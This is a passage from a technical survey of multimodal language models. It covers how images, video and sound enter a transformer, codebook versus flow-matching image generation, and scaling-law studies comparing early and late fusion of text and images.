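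The coordinates enter through rotary position codes, which most current language models use. The network splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. A query at position m rotates by mθ and a key at position n by nθ, so position affects their dot product only through the difference, (m − n)θ, which depends on how far apart the tokens are. Different pairs rotate at different speeds θ, fast for short distances and slow for long ones.

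Time needs slower rotations than height and width, because a long text or video can have up to a million steps but an image only a few hundred rows. Diao and colleagues also wanted to leave the language model's existing position codes intact, so they added new query and key entries for height and width, which increased the number of weights per layer by about 10%.

A model that receives sound and video together needs more than a frame count to align them. According to An and colleagues, Qwen3-Omni bases its time coordinate on actual time so that sound and video stay aligned in a long recording. GLM-5V-Turbo instead inserts time tokens between the frames.

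### Why text looks back and patches look both ways

During training, a language model must not use later tokens to predict earlier ones. A mask blocks the later tokens by setting their attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their attention weights zero.

The model doesn't predict the patches of an input photograph one after another, so it doesn't need to hide later patches from earlier ones. Hiding them would even do harm, because the top-left patch could then gather no information from the rest of the picture. NEO and PixelUMM therefore use a mixed mask, in which a word gathers information only from what comes before it, while a patch also gathers information from every other patch of the same image. With separately sampled video frames, PixelUMM lets later frames use earlier ones but not the reverse.

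*Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much two-way attention within images improves image generation, using FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better). With linear patch layers, two-way attention improved FID from 61.3 to 20.3. With a small convolutional network called a U-Net before and after the transformer, it improved FID only from 16.8 to 16.7, because the U-Net already mixes neighbouring patches in both directions. Two-way attention within images therefore matters most in the models with the simplest input layers.

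### Producing images symbol by symbol

Once images are codes, a transformer can produce them in the same way as text. At each step, it assigns a probability to every word and every image code in its vocabulary and picks the next one. The training loss, called cross-entropy, is

L_text = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here yᵢ is the i-th token and n is the number of tokens. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at 0.01, it adds 4.6.

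Emu3 uses this loss for everything, but halves it on image codes because a picture's 4,096 codes would otherwise outweigh a caption of perhaps fifty words. Producing the codes one at a time is slow, so Emu3.5 adds a short round of training that lets it predict an image's codes in parallel, making generation about 20 times faster per image.

### Producing images from noise

Diffusion and flow matching avoid the rounding, because they produce continuous numbers. In both methods, researchers add noise to real images and train the network to undo it. Flow matching has the simpler formula, given here in the form used by *JUICE* (2026). Take a clean patch x and random noise ε of the same size, and mix them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

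xₜ = (1 − t)·ε + t·x

As t rises from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from noise to image, with velocity x − ε. The network receives the mixture and has to predict that velocity. Its loss is the average squared error:

L_image = ‖v_θ(xₜ) − (x − ε)‖²

Suppose one colour value is 0.8 and its noise value is −0.4. At t = 0.25 the mixture is −0.1, and the correct velocity is 1.2. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict a velocity, moves a small step in that direction and repeats. If every prediction were perfect, four steps of 0.25 would take the value from −0.4 to 0.8. A single large step doesn't work well, because many different pictures fit the words "a mug on a shelf" and the first prediction is roughly an average over them. The predictions become more specific as a particular mug takes shape.

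Transfusion brought this kind of generation into a language model in 2024. Zhou and colleagues used diffusion, in which the network predicts the noise ε instead of the velocity, and took 250 steps per image. They trained one transformer on text and images with a weighted sum of the two losses:

L = L_text + λ·L_image

They set λ to 5 after preliminary experiments. PixelUMM has a third term for video and, in its final training stage, weights text, images and video at 1, 10 and 30. The text loss measures probabilities and the other two measure squared errors in colour, so the weights don't show how much each medium matters relative to the others.

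A Transfusion model begins by writing text. When it produces the marker for the start of an image, the software adds a block of pure noise to the sequence, with one vector per image patch. The model then removes the noise in steps. At each step, the transformer processes the whole sequence again, and a slightly cleaner block replaces the previous one. When the image is done, the software adds an end marker and the model goes back to writing text.

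Noise causes a problem when the same model also has to interpret images. In a fifth of Transfusion's training pairs, the picture came before the caption, so the model had to describe pictures that were partly noise. Capping the noise on those pictures raised the captioning score from 25.4 to 29.4. PixelUMM processes text and clean images with one set of weights and noisy images with another. The two groups of tokens interact only in the attention operation, so much of the transformer consists of two sets of weights with the same design.

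Several models vary this approach. *UniSpace* (2026) also combines cross-entropy for text with flow matching for images, but it applies the flow matching to features from a fixed encoder and uses the same features to interpret images. The model in *Representation Forcing for Bottleneck-Free Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) first predicts a rough description of the image as tokens, then produces the pixels. It understood images better than a version that generated them through a VAE. *Multimodal Flow* (2026) uses flow matching for text as well, in blocks of several words.

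### What each choice gives up

| Method | Tokens for the mug photograph | Main loss of detail | Output of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and projection (LLaVA-1.5) | 576 | shrinking and the encoder | none |
| Raw patches (NEO) | 256 | 1,024 pixels per token | none |
| Raw patches (PixelUMM) | 1,024 | none required at the input | flow matching |
| Codebook (Emu3) | 4,096 | rounding to 32,768 codes | next-token prediction |
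| Codebook (Emu3.5) | 1,024 | rounding to 131,072 codes | next-token prediction |

The best direct evidence on rounding comes from Zhou and colleagues, who trained Transfusion and a copy of Chameleon on the same data with the same amount of computation. The image compressors were the same, except that Chameleon's rounded its output to entries in a codebook. At 7 billion weights, Transfusion had a better FID (16.8 against 29.6) and a better captioning score (27.2 against 18.0). By their estimate, Transfusion needed a thirty-fourth of the computation to match Chameleon's FID.

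Transfusion was also better at plain text, which both models handle in the same way, and this suggests that rounding wasn't the only difference. Chameleon's training had been unstable, and its developers had changed the transformer and lowered the learning rate to keep it under control. An and colleagues trace such instability to words and image codes competing in one softmax, which can make the network's internal values grow until training fails. A main remedy is to normalise queries and keys before comparing them. In smaller models, Zhou and colleagues separated the effects on perplexity (lower is better):

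| Training | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|
| Text only | 10.1 |
| Text and images with diffusion (Transfusion) | 10.4 |
| Text only, with Chameleon's stability changes | 11.0 |
| Text and image codes (Chameleon) | 11.8 |

About half of Chameleon's loss on text therefore came from the stability changes rather than the codes. Codebook models have also improved since. On GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for, Chameleon scored 0.39, Transfusion 0.63 and Emu3 0.66, although Emu3 used a program to expand the short prompts. But a codebook still discards information before the transformer can use it, and *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) repeats this objection for current video models.

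Continuous models have stability problems too. Wei and colleagues saw occasional spikes in the loss when they trained on pixels, and Diao and colleagues warn that teaching vision to an already trained language model can destabilise training and damage its grasp of language. Using a pretrained encoder is the safest option for stability because only the projection is trained from scratch.

Transfusion still relied on a separately trained VAE. The main reason to drop it, according to *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), is that without a fixed compressor, developers can train everything from pixels to output together. But the transformer then has to handle fine detail itself. PixelUMM's linear output layer leaves faint grid lines in smooth areas such as sky. Convolutional output layers reduced the lines but needed 6 to 17 times as much computation for that step, and the released model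 doesn't use them.

Larger patches reduce the number of tokens but make images harder to generate. Wei and colleagues compared patches of 32 by 32 pixels with patches of 16 by 16. The larger patches let the model train on four times as many images per step, but it took longer to learn to generate images. When Zhou and colleagues used linear layers and cut the number of tokens per image from 256 to 16, FID worsened from 20.3 to 43.5. With a U-Net at both ends, FID hardly changed (16.7 and 16.1). A transformer of 0.37 billion weights with a U-Net even scored slightly better than one of 7 billion with linear layers, 18.1 against 18.6. As with Perceiver IO, adding a few layers with built-in assumptions about images improved the result as much as using a far larger general network.

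### Sound

Most models that take in sound follow the LLaVA pattern. The recording is first converted into a spectrogram, which has two axes, time and frequency, so it can be cut into patches or processed with convolutions like a picture. In Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, an NVIDIA model from April 2026, an audio encoder shortens the time axis eightfold, and a small network converts the result into tokens for the language model. With a typical spectrogram of 100 columns per second, this gives 12.5 tokens per second.

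For output, many speech models use an audio codec, which does for sound what the VQ-VAE does for images. One codebook is too coarse for a natural voice, so codecs use several in sequence. Each one encodes the error left by the previous ones, a method called residual vector quantisation. Suppose the value to encode is 0.83 and the first codebook contains 0, 0.5 and 1. The codec picks 1, which leaves an error of −0.17. If the next codebook has steps of 0.1, the codec picks −0.2, and the total of 0.8 is 0.03 off. Eight codebooks of 2,048 entries each store only 16,384 vectors but allow 2,048⁸ combinations.

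Training makes the early codes in Mimi, the codec of the speech model Moshi, match features from a speech-recognition-style network, so they mostly encode what someone says. The later codes in such codecs add acoustic detail.

Eight codes per moment would make the sequence eight times longer. Qwen3-Omni avoids this by having a small extra module predict the remaining codes of each moment together. A light convolutional network then turns the codes into a sound wave piece by piece, so playback can start before the sentence is complete. Flow matching also works for sound. CosyVoice uses tokens for the content of speech and a flow-matching module for the voice and its emotion.

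### A token budget for ten seconds of video

Video can enter as separate frames or as blocks that span several frames. PixelUMM uses both methods: it either samples one frame per second and cuts it into ordinary patches, or samples four frames per second and turns each block of 16 by 16 pixels across four frames into one token. Both methods give the same number of tokens per second of video.

The table shows what ten seconds would need at 512 by 512 pixels. The sound column is based on 12.5 tokens per second for input and a codec with eight codes at the same rate for output. PixelUMM and Emu3 don't process sound, so for them the column shows what sound would add.

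| Method | Video tokens | Sound tokens | Pairs of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, 1 frame per second, NEO's patches | 2,560 | 125 | about 7 million |
| Input, 4 frames per second, PixelUMM's blocks | 10,240 | 125 | about 107 million |
| Output, 24 frames per second, PixelUMM's blocks | 61,440 | 1,000 | about 3.9 billion |
| Output, 24 frames per second, Emu3's codes | 245,760 | 1,000 | about 61 billion |

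Emu3 can process at most 131,072 tokens at once, enough for little more than five seconds at this rate. Developers save tokens in various ways. PixelUMM shrinks input video to 448 by 448 pixels, which cuts the token count from 10,240 to 7,840. Kimi K2.5 averages neighbouring frames, and InternVL-3.5 uses 256 tokens for a detailed part of an image but only 64 for plain background. Emu3.5 was trained on an average of 0.27 frames per second of internet video, or about three frames every ten seconds.

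Sound accounts for very few of the tokens. In the PixelUMM row, video tokens outnumber sound tokens by 82 to 1. The Perceiver already made too little use of the soundtrack at 26 to 1.

A low frame rate is a bigger risk for a robot than for a chatbot. A mug that slips off a shelf one metre high hits the floor in less than half a second, so a model that samples one frame per second can miss the fall entirely. Common video tests hardly measure that risk. On MVBench, a set of questions about short clips, a fine-tuned PixelUMM scored 67.7 at four frames per second and 68.1 at one.

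## Should all kinds of data be trained together from the start?

After choosing how images enter the transformer, developers have to decide when to add them to training. In late fusion, they train a language model on text first and add the other modalities afterwards. In early fusion, they mix all modalities from the first training step. Both methods can produce the same architecture with the same number of weights, so the choice concerns only the order of the training data.

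The main advantage of late fusion is that it reuses an existing language model. Good language models train on trillions of tokens, and a developer who already has one needs only a comparatively short second stage, which for LLaVA took about 750,000 examples. But by then the weights are suited to text, and a sudden switch to picture captions can damage the model's language ability. Early fusion avoids this problem because the mix of data never changes abruptly, but the developer has to pay for a full training run and can't start from a finished language model.

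### Two meanings of "early fusion"

Researchers use "early fusion" to describe either when the modalities are mixed or whether the model has a separate image encoder. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, use it for timing, and all their models have a pretrained encoder. An and colleagues use it for models without a separate encoder, and call a jointly trained model with an encoder "mid-fusion". Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, call a model without an encoder "early" and a model with one "late", although they trained both kinds on all the data from the first step.

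"Native" is no clearer. Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NaViL*, apply it even to a model that starts from a finished language model.

The open model Kimi K2.5 has ended up under all three labels. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study led from Meta, lists it as early fusion, and An and colleagues list it as mid-fusion. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, cite it as an example of late fusion. Below, "early" and "late" refer only to timing, which leaves four possible combinations:

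| | With an image encoder | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Text first | LLaVA | NEO |
| Everything from the start | early-fusion runs by Liew and colleagues | models by Wu and colleagues |

### Does a model need the encoder?

Most of the evidence comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to many small training runs to predict the results of larger ones. The usual form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

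L is the loss (lower is better), N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Training takes roughly 6·N·D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model must be trained on less data. The compute-optimal model size is the one that gives the lowest loss for that budget.

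Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models, mostly with 0.3 to 4 billion weights, on captioned pictures, web pages that mix text with pictures, and plain text. Some models took raw image patches through one linear layer. Others had an image encoder built like CLIP's but trained from scratch. The loss fell with compute C at almost the same rate for both kinds, as C^−0.0492 without the encoder and C^−0.0494 with it, so ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The encoder-free models were slightly ahead at small sizes, trained faster and used less memory. After fine-tuning, a model with 1.5 billion weights and no encoder averaged 47.6 on five sets of questions about pictures, compared with 46.8 for one with an encoder.

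In practice, though, developers usually use a pretrained encoder. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* with mixture-of-experts models in eleven sizes, using between 71 million and 2.4 billion weights per token. A mixture of experts sends each token through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks. One family of models had the encoder SigLIP 2, and the other took in raw image patches.

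The two families reached almost the same text loss for the same compute. On image data, the encoder-free models needed about 1.6 times as much compute at the largest budget in the fit, but their loss fell faster as compute grew. The extrapolated curves cross at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, with an 80% interval from 4.2 × 10²¹ to 10²². Chen and colleagues estimate that Kimi K2.5's pretraining took about 10²⁵ operations, so a frontier developer could do without the pretrained encoder if the extrapolation holds.

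The crossing point depends on the content. Encoder-free models had almost caught up on science and mathematics problems and were closing the gap quickly on charts. The fitted curves cross much later for captions, text in images, and screenshots of software, so computer-using agents would be among the last to benefit.

Training without an encoder also started slowly, with the loss on image data barely falling before it dropped sharply. Chen and colleagues suspect a chicken-and-egg problem. The loss applies only to text tokens, so the network learns to process patches only as far as the text tokens gather information from them, and at first the patches contain nothing useful. In one layer of an 8-billion-weight model, the share of attention on image tokens rose from 0.217 before the drop to 0.645 after it.

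The two studies disagree about small models because Shukor and colleagues' encoder started untrained, while Chen and colleagues' had already learned from a huge image collection. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) counts that earlier training as part of the compute budget. With 1.7 billion weights and about 10²² operations in total, using up to 15% of the compute to pretrain the encoder gave about the same results as training it from scratch together with the language model, while using 60% gave clearly worse results. The advantage of a pretrained encoder therefore seems to come mostly from compute that somebody else has already used, which is a good reason to download one but not to pretrain a new one.

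### The compute price of adding images

Every image in the training mix takes compute that could have gone to text. To measure this effect for early fusion, Wu and colleagues trained encoder-free mixture-of-experts models from scratch. The models had 71 million to 3 billion active weights and were trained on up to 250 billion text tokens and up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. Wu and colleagues then estimated how much total compute a mixed model needs to match the text loss of a text-only model.

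Let the text-only run take one unit of compute. Adding 0.2 multimodal tokens per text token, with the same model and the same text, raises the total to 1.2 units. According to the fitted curves, the mixed model needs only 0.915 of that to match the text-only loss:

1.2 × 0.915 = 1.098

The price is therefore 9.8% more compute.

| Multimodal tokens per text token | Compute if simply added | Fraction of it needed | Total compute | Extra |
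|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.952 | 1.047 | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.915 | 1.098 | 9.8% |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.899 | 1.169 | 16.9% |

The extra training required is less than the added tokens would suggest because multimodal data also teaches the model something about language. In the middle row, 0.915 units go to text and 0.183 to multimodal data. The multimodal units replace 0.085 units of text training, or about 0.46 text units each. The same calculation gives 0.50 for the lowest ratio and 0.37 for the highest, so the benefit per token declines as the share of images grows. Some of the benefit surely comes from the words in the captions and web pages, not from the pictures.

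These figures come from fitted curves along which the model's size can change, so a developer who keeps the size fixed may not be able to recover the text loss with the same extra resources. Wu and colleagues also used the training loss instead of a separate test set, reasoning that the model processes each token only about once.

Benchmark results were similar. With the text held at 250 billion tokens, the average score over 16 text benchmarks was about the same at every ratio and model size, and text-only spatial reasoning improved. Early fusion doesn't seem to harm language noticeably as long as the developer adds images without cutting text to make room for them.

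### Dividing a larger budget

Developers can also use these fits to decide how to split a larger compute budget between model size and data. The table shows the compute-optimal growth in each for ten times more compute.

| Models and type of loss | Growth in model size | Growth in data |
|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues, no encoder, average loss | 3.4× | 3.0× |
| The same, as a mixture of experts | 2.3× | 4.5× |
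| Chen and colleagues, encoder, image data | 2.9× | 3.4× |
| Chen and colleagues, no encoder, image data | 3.7× | 2.7× |
| Chen and colleagues, no encoder, text | 2.7× | 3.7× |
| Wu and colleagues, no encoder, text | 4.5× | 2.2× |
| Wu and colleagues, no encoder, image data at ratio 0.3 | 4.2× | 2.4× |

Chen and colleagues' two rows for image data show that removing the encoder favours a larger transformer, which makes sense because the transformer has to take over the encoder's work. But the absolute numbers differ between studies. For text alone, the model grows 4.5-fold in Wu and colleagues' fit and only 2.7-fold in Chen and colleagues', although both teams trained encoder-free mixtures of experts. Chen and colleagues measure model size in operations per token instead of weights, but the two are nearly proportional. Differences within a study are therefore more trustworthy than the exponents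 themselves, and a developer planning a large run would have to fit new exponents.

### What happens when images arrive late

None of these fits separates early from late fusion, because they leave out when images enter training. Liew and colleagues trained models of 189 million to 3.5 billion weights, including a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder, first on text alone and then on a mixture of text and captioned pictures. They varied the length of the text-only stage and the share R of caption tokens in the mixture. In early fusion, the text-only stage has length zero.

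Their law predicts caption loss and text loss with the same formula, fitted separately for each:

L = L₀ + A·D^(−α) ± B·ρ(R)·Φ(S)

The first term, L₀, is the floor that remains after unlimited training.

The second term describes ordinary learning. D is an effective number of tokens, and an exchange rate w converts one kind of data into the other:

- For caption loss, D = caption tokens + 0.013 × text tokens.
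- For text loss, D = text tokens + 0.438 × caption tokens.

For caption loss, 100 billion text tokens are worth about 1.3 billion caption tokens, so a long text-only stage does almost nothing to prepare a model for captions. For text loss, 100 billion caption tokens are worth about 44 billion text tokens. That ratio of about 0.44 is within the range of 0.37 to 0.50 implied by Wu and colleagues' figures, even though the two teams measured it differently. Plain text and web pages that mix text and pictures are nearly interchangeable for reducing loss on such pages, with one plain text token worth 1.34 tokens from the pages.

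The third term describes the shock of changing the data. It is subtracted from the caption loss and added to the text loss, because the network's limited capacity shifts from text towards captions. It has three factors:

- B is the largest possible shift, 0.50 for captions and 0.74 for text.
- ρ(R) = kR/(kR + 1 − R) gives the fraction of that shift for a caption share R. It is 0 without captions and 1 with nothing else. The constant k is 1.95 for captions and 0.105 for text.
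- Φ(S) = 1 − (1 + (kR + 1 − R)·S/τ)^(−β) rises from 0 towards 1 as the number of tokens S in the mixed stage grows. The constants τ and β set how fast.

Suppose half the tokens in the mixed stage are captions, and the stage lasts about 10 billion tokens. For captions, ρ is 0.66 and Φ is 0.97, so the caption loss falls by an extra 0.32. For text, ρ is 0.095 and Φ is 0.91, so the text loss rises by 0.06. The model gets about two thirds of the possible benefit for captions and a tenth of the possible damage to text. The damage grows steeply as the share of captions rises. Liew and colleagues fitted the text formula only for caption shares up to 82%, because the model's command of language collapses when it trains on captions alone.

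The effect of timing follows from the formula. If the total amounts of text and captions are fixed, D and the second term are the same for every schedule, and only the shock differs. When captions start later, they are spread over fewer steps, so they make up a larger share of each step. This lowers the caption loss and raises the text loss. Late fusion therefore favours vision and early fusion favours text, at least as measured by loss.

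### The trade-off changes with size

Liew and colleagues then repeated the experiment with models of different sizes N. The shock to captions shrinks as N^−0.5, so a model four times larger gets half the bonus from late fusion, and one a hundred times larger gets a tenth. The shock to text had a fitted exponent of 0.02, so the damage is practically the same at every size.

They checked this on two models with a fixed budget of 56 billion tokens. The table shows three of their schedules.

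| Schedule | Caption share after the start | Caption loss, 300M | Text loss, 300M | Caption loss, 1B | Text loss, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions from the first step | 45% | 1.149 | 3.410 | 0.966 | 3.026 |
| Captions late, with some text | 78% | 1.049 | 3.534 | 0.903 | 3.159 |
| All text first, then only captions | 100% | 0.990 | 6.314 | 0.871 | 5.854 |

The middle row is the realistic form of late fusion, since no developer wants the collapse in the last row. Compared with early fusion, it lowered the caption loss by 0.100 in the small model but by only 0.063 in the larger one. It also raised the text loss by 0.125 in the small model and slightly more, 0.133, in the larger one.

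However, the bonus shrank more slowly than the formula predicts. The larger model has about four times as many weights, so the bonus should have halved, but it fell by only 37% between these two schedules. The bonus clearly shrinks as models grow, but the exponent is too uncertain to estimate how much of it remains in a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

### Why lower vision loss didn't bring better answers

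The late-fusion bonus also disappeared when Liew and colleagues tested the models with questions about pictures. Models at this stage can't follow instructions reliably, so the team turned each question and its possible answers into statements, and counted an answer as correct if the model gave the true statement the highest probability. On the MME test, the larger model scored 70.6% with early fusion, 70.9% with late fusion and some text, and 68.4% with captions alone at the end. On GQA, the same three setups scored 41.3%, 41.6% and 42.1%. The smaller model's GQA scores fell from 41.0% to 39.7% and 38.7%. Text benchmark scores, by contrast, followed the text loss closely. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, the larger model's score fell from 48.6% to 45.7% and 31.4% across the three setups.

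Liew and colleagues suggest that a question about a picture requires both vision and language, so a gain in one can't make up for a loss in the other. The vision scores did improve from the smaller model to the larger one, which had lower losses on both. Caption loss may also be a poor measure of vision, because a model that trains on captions near the end gets better at predicting their typical length and wording, which lowers the loss without helping it recognise more in the picture. Chance also affects the scores. The MME score is based on 1,158 pairs of statements, so differences of a point or two mean little.

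*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports that models got steadily worse at nearly all visual tasks the later their training on images began. This appears to contradict the finding on caption loss, but the experiment can't separate the effect of starting late from the effect of training on less image data. Each run used one trillion tokens, starting with up to 800 billion tokens of text, followed by an even mix of text and image data. A model that started on images after 800 billion tokens got only 100 billion tokens of image data, and one that started immediately got 500 billion, whereas Liew and colleagues kept the amounts equal.

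A second, fairer experiment in the same study kept the amounts of text, captioning and image-generation data fixed but trained on them in three separate stages. All six orders did worse on visual tasks than training on everything together. Replaying some earlier data in each stage (12.5% of the mix) helped only a little. The results agree better with Liew and colleagues' benchmark results than with their caption loss, and they suggest that a model needs its language ability intact to use what it learns about pictures. Measurements inside the networks also showed models that started on images late relying less on the image, an effect the researchers call "vision laziness".

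### When data is scarce

Early fusion looks less attractive to a developer with limited data. Tian and colleagues trained models on pictures and captions from the web, starting either from a trained language model or from scratch. The model trained from scratch needed more than ten times as much data to reach a similar loss, and it still wrote worse captions. This test puts early fusion at a disadvantage, because the model trained from scratch learned language only from web captions, while a real early-fusion run would include plenty of ordinary text.

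NaViL-2B starts from a language model with 1.8 billion weights and adds an untrained visual encoder. For the first 500 million image-caption pairs, its developers froze the language weights and trained only the new visual parts, which protects the model's ability with text. NaViL-2B averaged 67.1 on seven general tests, while InternVL-2.5-2B, which combines the same language model with a pretrained encoder, averaged 67.0. On seven sets of questions about pictures and documents, NaViL-2B scored slightly lower, at 75.1 against 76.5.

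Tian and colleagues also varied the size of the encoder from 75 million to 2.4 billion weights. A larger encoder helped only up to a point, and that point was higher for larger language models. Developers who attach the same encoder to every model in a family are therefore probably wasting compute on the small models or limiting the large ones.

Shukor and colleagues ran a similar comparison with more varied data. One of their models started from a billion-weight language model already trained on more than two trillion text tokens. A model trained from scratch caught up with it on captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens, but might need up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and mixed web pages. That is still less than the two trillion tokens used to train the language model, so early fusion takes less training if the developer has to do both stages. For a small laboratory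 that can download the language model for free, late fusion takes much less.

These studies suggest that a robotics team should start from a model that someone else has trained, although none of them included the much scarcer data from a robot's joints and touch sensors.

### How far the studies can be compared

| Study | What changed between models | Image encoder | Active weights, in billions |
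|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues | encoder or none | untrained at the start | 0.3–4 |
| Tian and colleagues | trained or untrained language model | untrained at the start | 0.5–7, language model only |
| Wu and colleagues | share of multimodal data | none | 0.07–3 |
| Chen and colleagues | encoder or none | pretrained | 0.07–2.4 |
| *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* | when images start | pretrained | about 1.5 |
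| Liew and colleagues | when images start | pretrained | 0.2–3.5 |

In these studies, a head start lost value as training grew. Chen and colleagues found this for a pretrained encoder, Shukor and colleagues for a pretrained language model, and Liew and colleagues for the advantage late fusion gives vision. In the studies that measured text separately, mixing in images from the start did little harm to language if the model still got enough text.

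The numbers from these studies can't be combined. Wu and colleagues' 9.8% is the penalty for adding images to an early-fusion model, and doesn't show whether late fusion would have had a smaller one. Shukor and colleagues' "late fusion" models never had a text-only stage, so their near-tie with the encoder-free models isn't evidence about when to start training on text and images together. Losses from different studies aren't comparable either, because they depend on the test data and on how the software splits text into tokens. All these models are also small compared with Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

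### What published models do

Late fusion is still the dominant approach, according to Wu and colleagues. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* points out that even models that also generate images usually start from a finished language model. But several of the largest recent models add images much earlier. The same study counts Llama 4, Gemini and Kimi K2.5 as early fusion, and Liew and colleagues say Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K2.5 mix the modalities from the start or early in training.

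Encoders remain the norm here too. Liew and colleagues list Mistral Large 4 and Qwen3.8-Omni among the open models with a pretrained one. The exceptions are recent. Chen and colleagues name Gemma 4 12B Unified and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as large models without an encoder. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* cites a Kimi model whose developers trained the encoder from scratch together with the language model. Gemini is the only leading closed model in these classifications, and none of the studies reports how OpenAI or Anthropic combine text and images in training.

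## Do the kinds of data help or hinder one another?

Developers who train one model on several modalities hope that each will improve the others. Photographs of mugs on shelves might teach a model something about the word "on", and a model trained on text about mugs might need fewer photographs to recognise one. The modalities might also compete for the same weights. Researchers call the helpful case synergy and the harmful one competition. They usually compare the shared model with a pair of separate models, each trained on the same amount of data from its own modality. If the shared model does better than the pair, there is synergy.

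### A language model applied to pictures and proteins

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, tested how much of what a network learns from text carries over to other data. They froze the attention weights of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, along with its feed-forward networks, the small networks that process each token separately after attention. They trained only new input and output layers, the position codes and the settings of the normalisation steps, which rescale each vector. For small photographs, these made up 0.086% of the weights. The parts of a picture could therefore exchange information only through attention learned from text.

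The table compares this model with frozen transformers whose weights came from elsewhere.

| Source of the frozen weights | Arithmetic expressions | Handwritten digits | Small photographs | Protein folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 38.4% | 98.0% | 68.2% | 12.7% |
| Images | 37.4% | 97.8% | 72.5% | 7.5% |
| Memorising strings of bits | 35.4% | 97.8% | 62.6% | 7.8% |
| Random numbers | 34.3% | 91.7% | 61.7% | 9.3% |

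Text pretraining beat random weights on all four tasks, so some of what the network learned from text carried over. On photographs, text pretraining added 6.5 points, while image pretraining added 10.8. For proteins, text was the best pretraining, perhaps because protein sequences, like sentences, consist of discrete units with a kind of grammar. But the network with random weights came close on most tasks, which suggests that much of the result came from the transformer's design and the few trained parts.

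Lu and colleagues also reported that frozen models performed about as well as fully trained ones, but the comparison was uneven. On photographs, the frozen model had 36 layers and scored 72.1%, while the fully trained one had 3 layers and scored 70.3%. The fully trained model was smaller because deeper networks were hard to train on so little data. The experiment also couldn't show any competition between kinds of data, since the weights learned from text never changed.

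### Competition that fades with size

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, measured competition directly. They ran more than 250 training experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images, computer code and molecules, with models of 8 million to 30 billion weights. Every kind of data became a sequence of discrete codes, and all the codes went through the same weights. For seven pairs, mixed half and half, the team fitted this formula:

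L = ½(Lᵢ + Lⱼ) − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

Lᵢ and Lⱼ are the losses of two separate models, and N and D again stand for weights and training tokens. C is the largest possible benefit from what the two kinds of data have in common. The last two terms describe competition, which shrinks as the model and the dataset grow. Synergy begins when C is larger than the sum of those two terms.

For speech and text, the fit put that point at about 30 billion weights and 45 billion tokens. The team then trained a 30-billion-weight model on both, and it clearly outperformed the corresponding separate models.

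This is good evidence for one pair. For the other pairs, the result follows largely from the assumed formula, in which C is constant and the competition terms shrink towards zero, so any pair with a positive C must reach synergy at some size. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) traces the "competition barrier" in these results to that assumption. It also points out that several studies of this kind added plain text to captioned pictures, which changed both the amount of data and the share of matched pairs, so they did not isolate the effect of pairing.

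The formula also predicts only the average loss, so a large gain for speech could hide a small loss for text. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) instead fits a separate coefficient for each direction of transfer and adds a term for interference among three modalities at once.

### Text, pictures and video from scratch

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied the two directions separately. The team, from Meta and New York University, trained transformers on text, video, captioned pictures and recordings of robots moving around, using Transfusion's method with flow matching for the images. The standard model uses 1.5 billion weights per token. The transformers were trained from scratch, but SigLIP 2, the frozen encoder that turns each image into 256 tokens, had already been trained on pictures paired with text.

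To measure the effect on language, the team compared a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with models trained on the same text plus about 520 billion multimodal tokens. On ordinary web text, adding silent, unlabelled video gave slightly better perplexity than text alone. Adding captioned pictures gave the worst perplexity of all the mixtures. On a second, less typical collection of text, every mixture did somewhat worse than text alone.

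Tong and colleagues conclude that the pictures do little harm and that the damage comes from the language of captions, which differs from that of web pages. Captions did more damage when their average meaning, by a standard measure of text similarity, was further from that of web text. Tong and colleagues compared only three sources of captions, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it fits Liew and colleagues' finding that text loss rises with the share of captions.

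The benefit was clearer in the other direction, where adding text to a fixed amount of image data consistently improved image generation. Some of that gain is unsurprising, because the tests check whether a picture matches a written prompt. The team also trained models on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures plus 80 billion tokens of plain text, captioned pictures or unlabelled video. Each answered such questions better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of picture questions alone. Collections of these questions are fairly small, so the specialised model may have been trained on the same examples many times, which would make the mixtures look better than they are.

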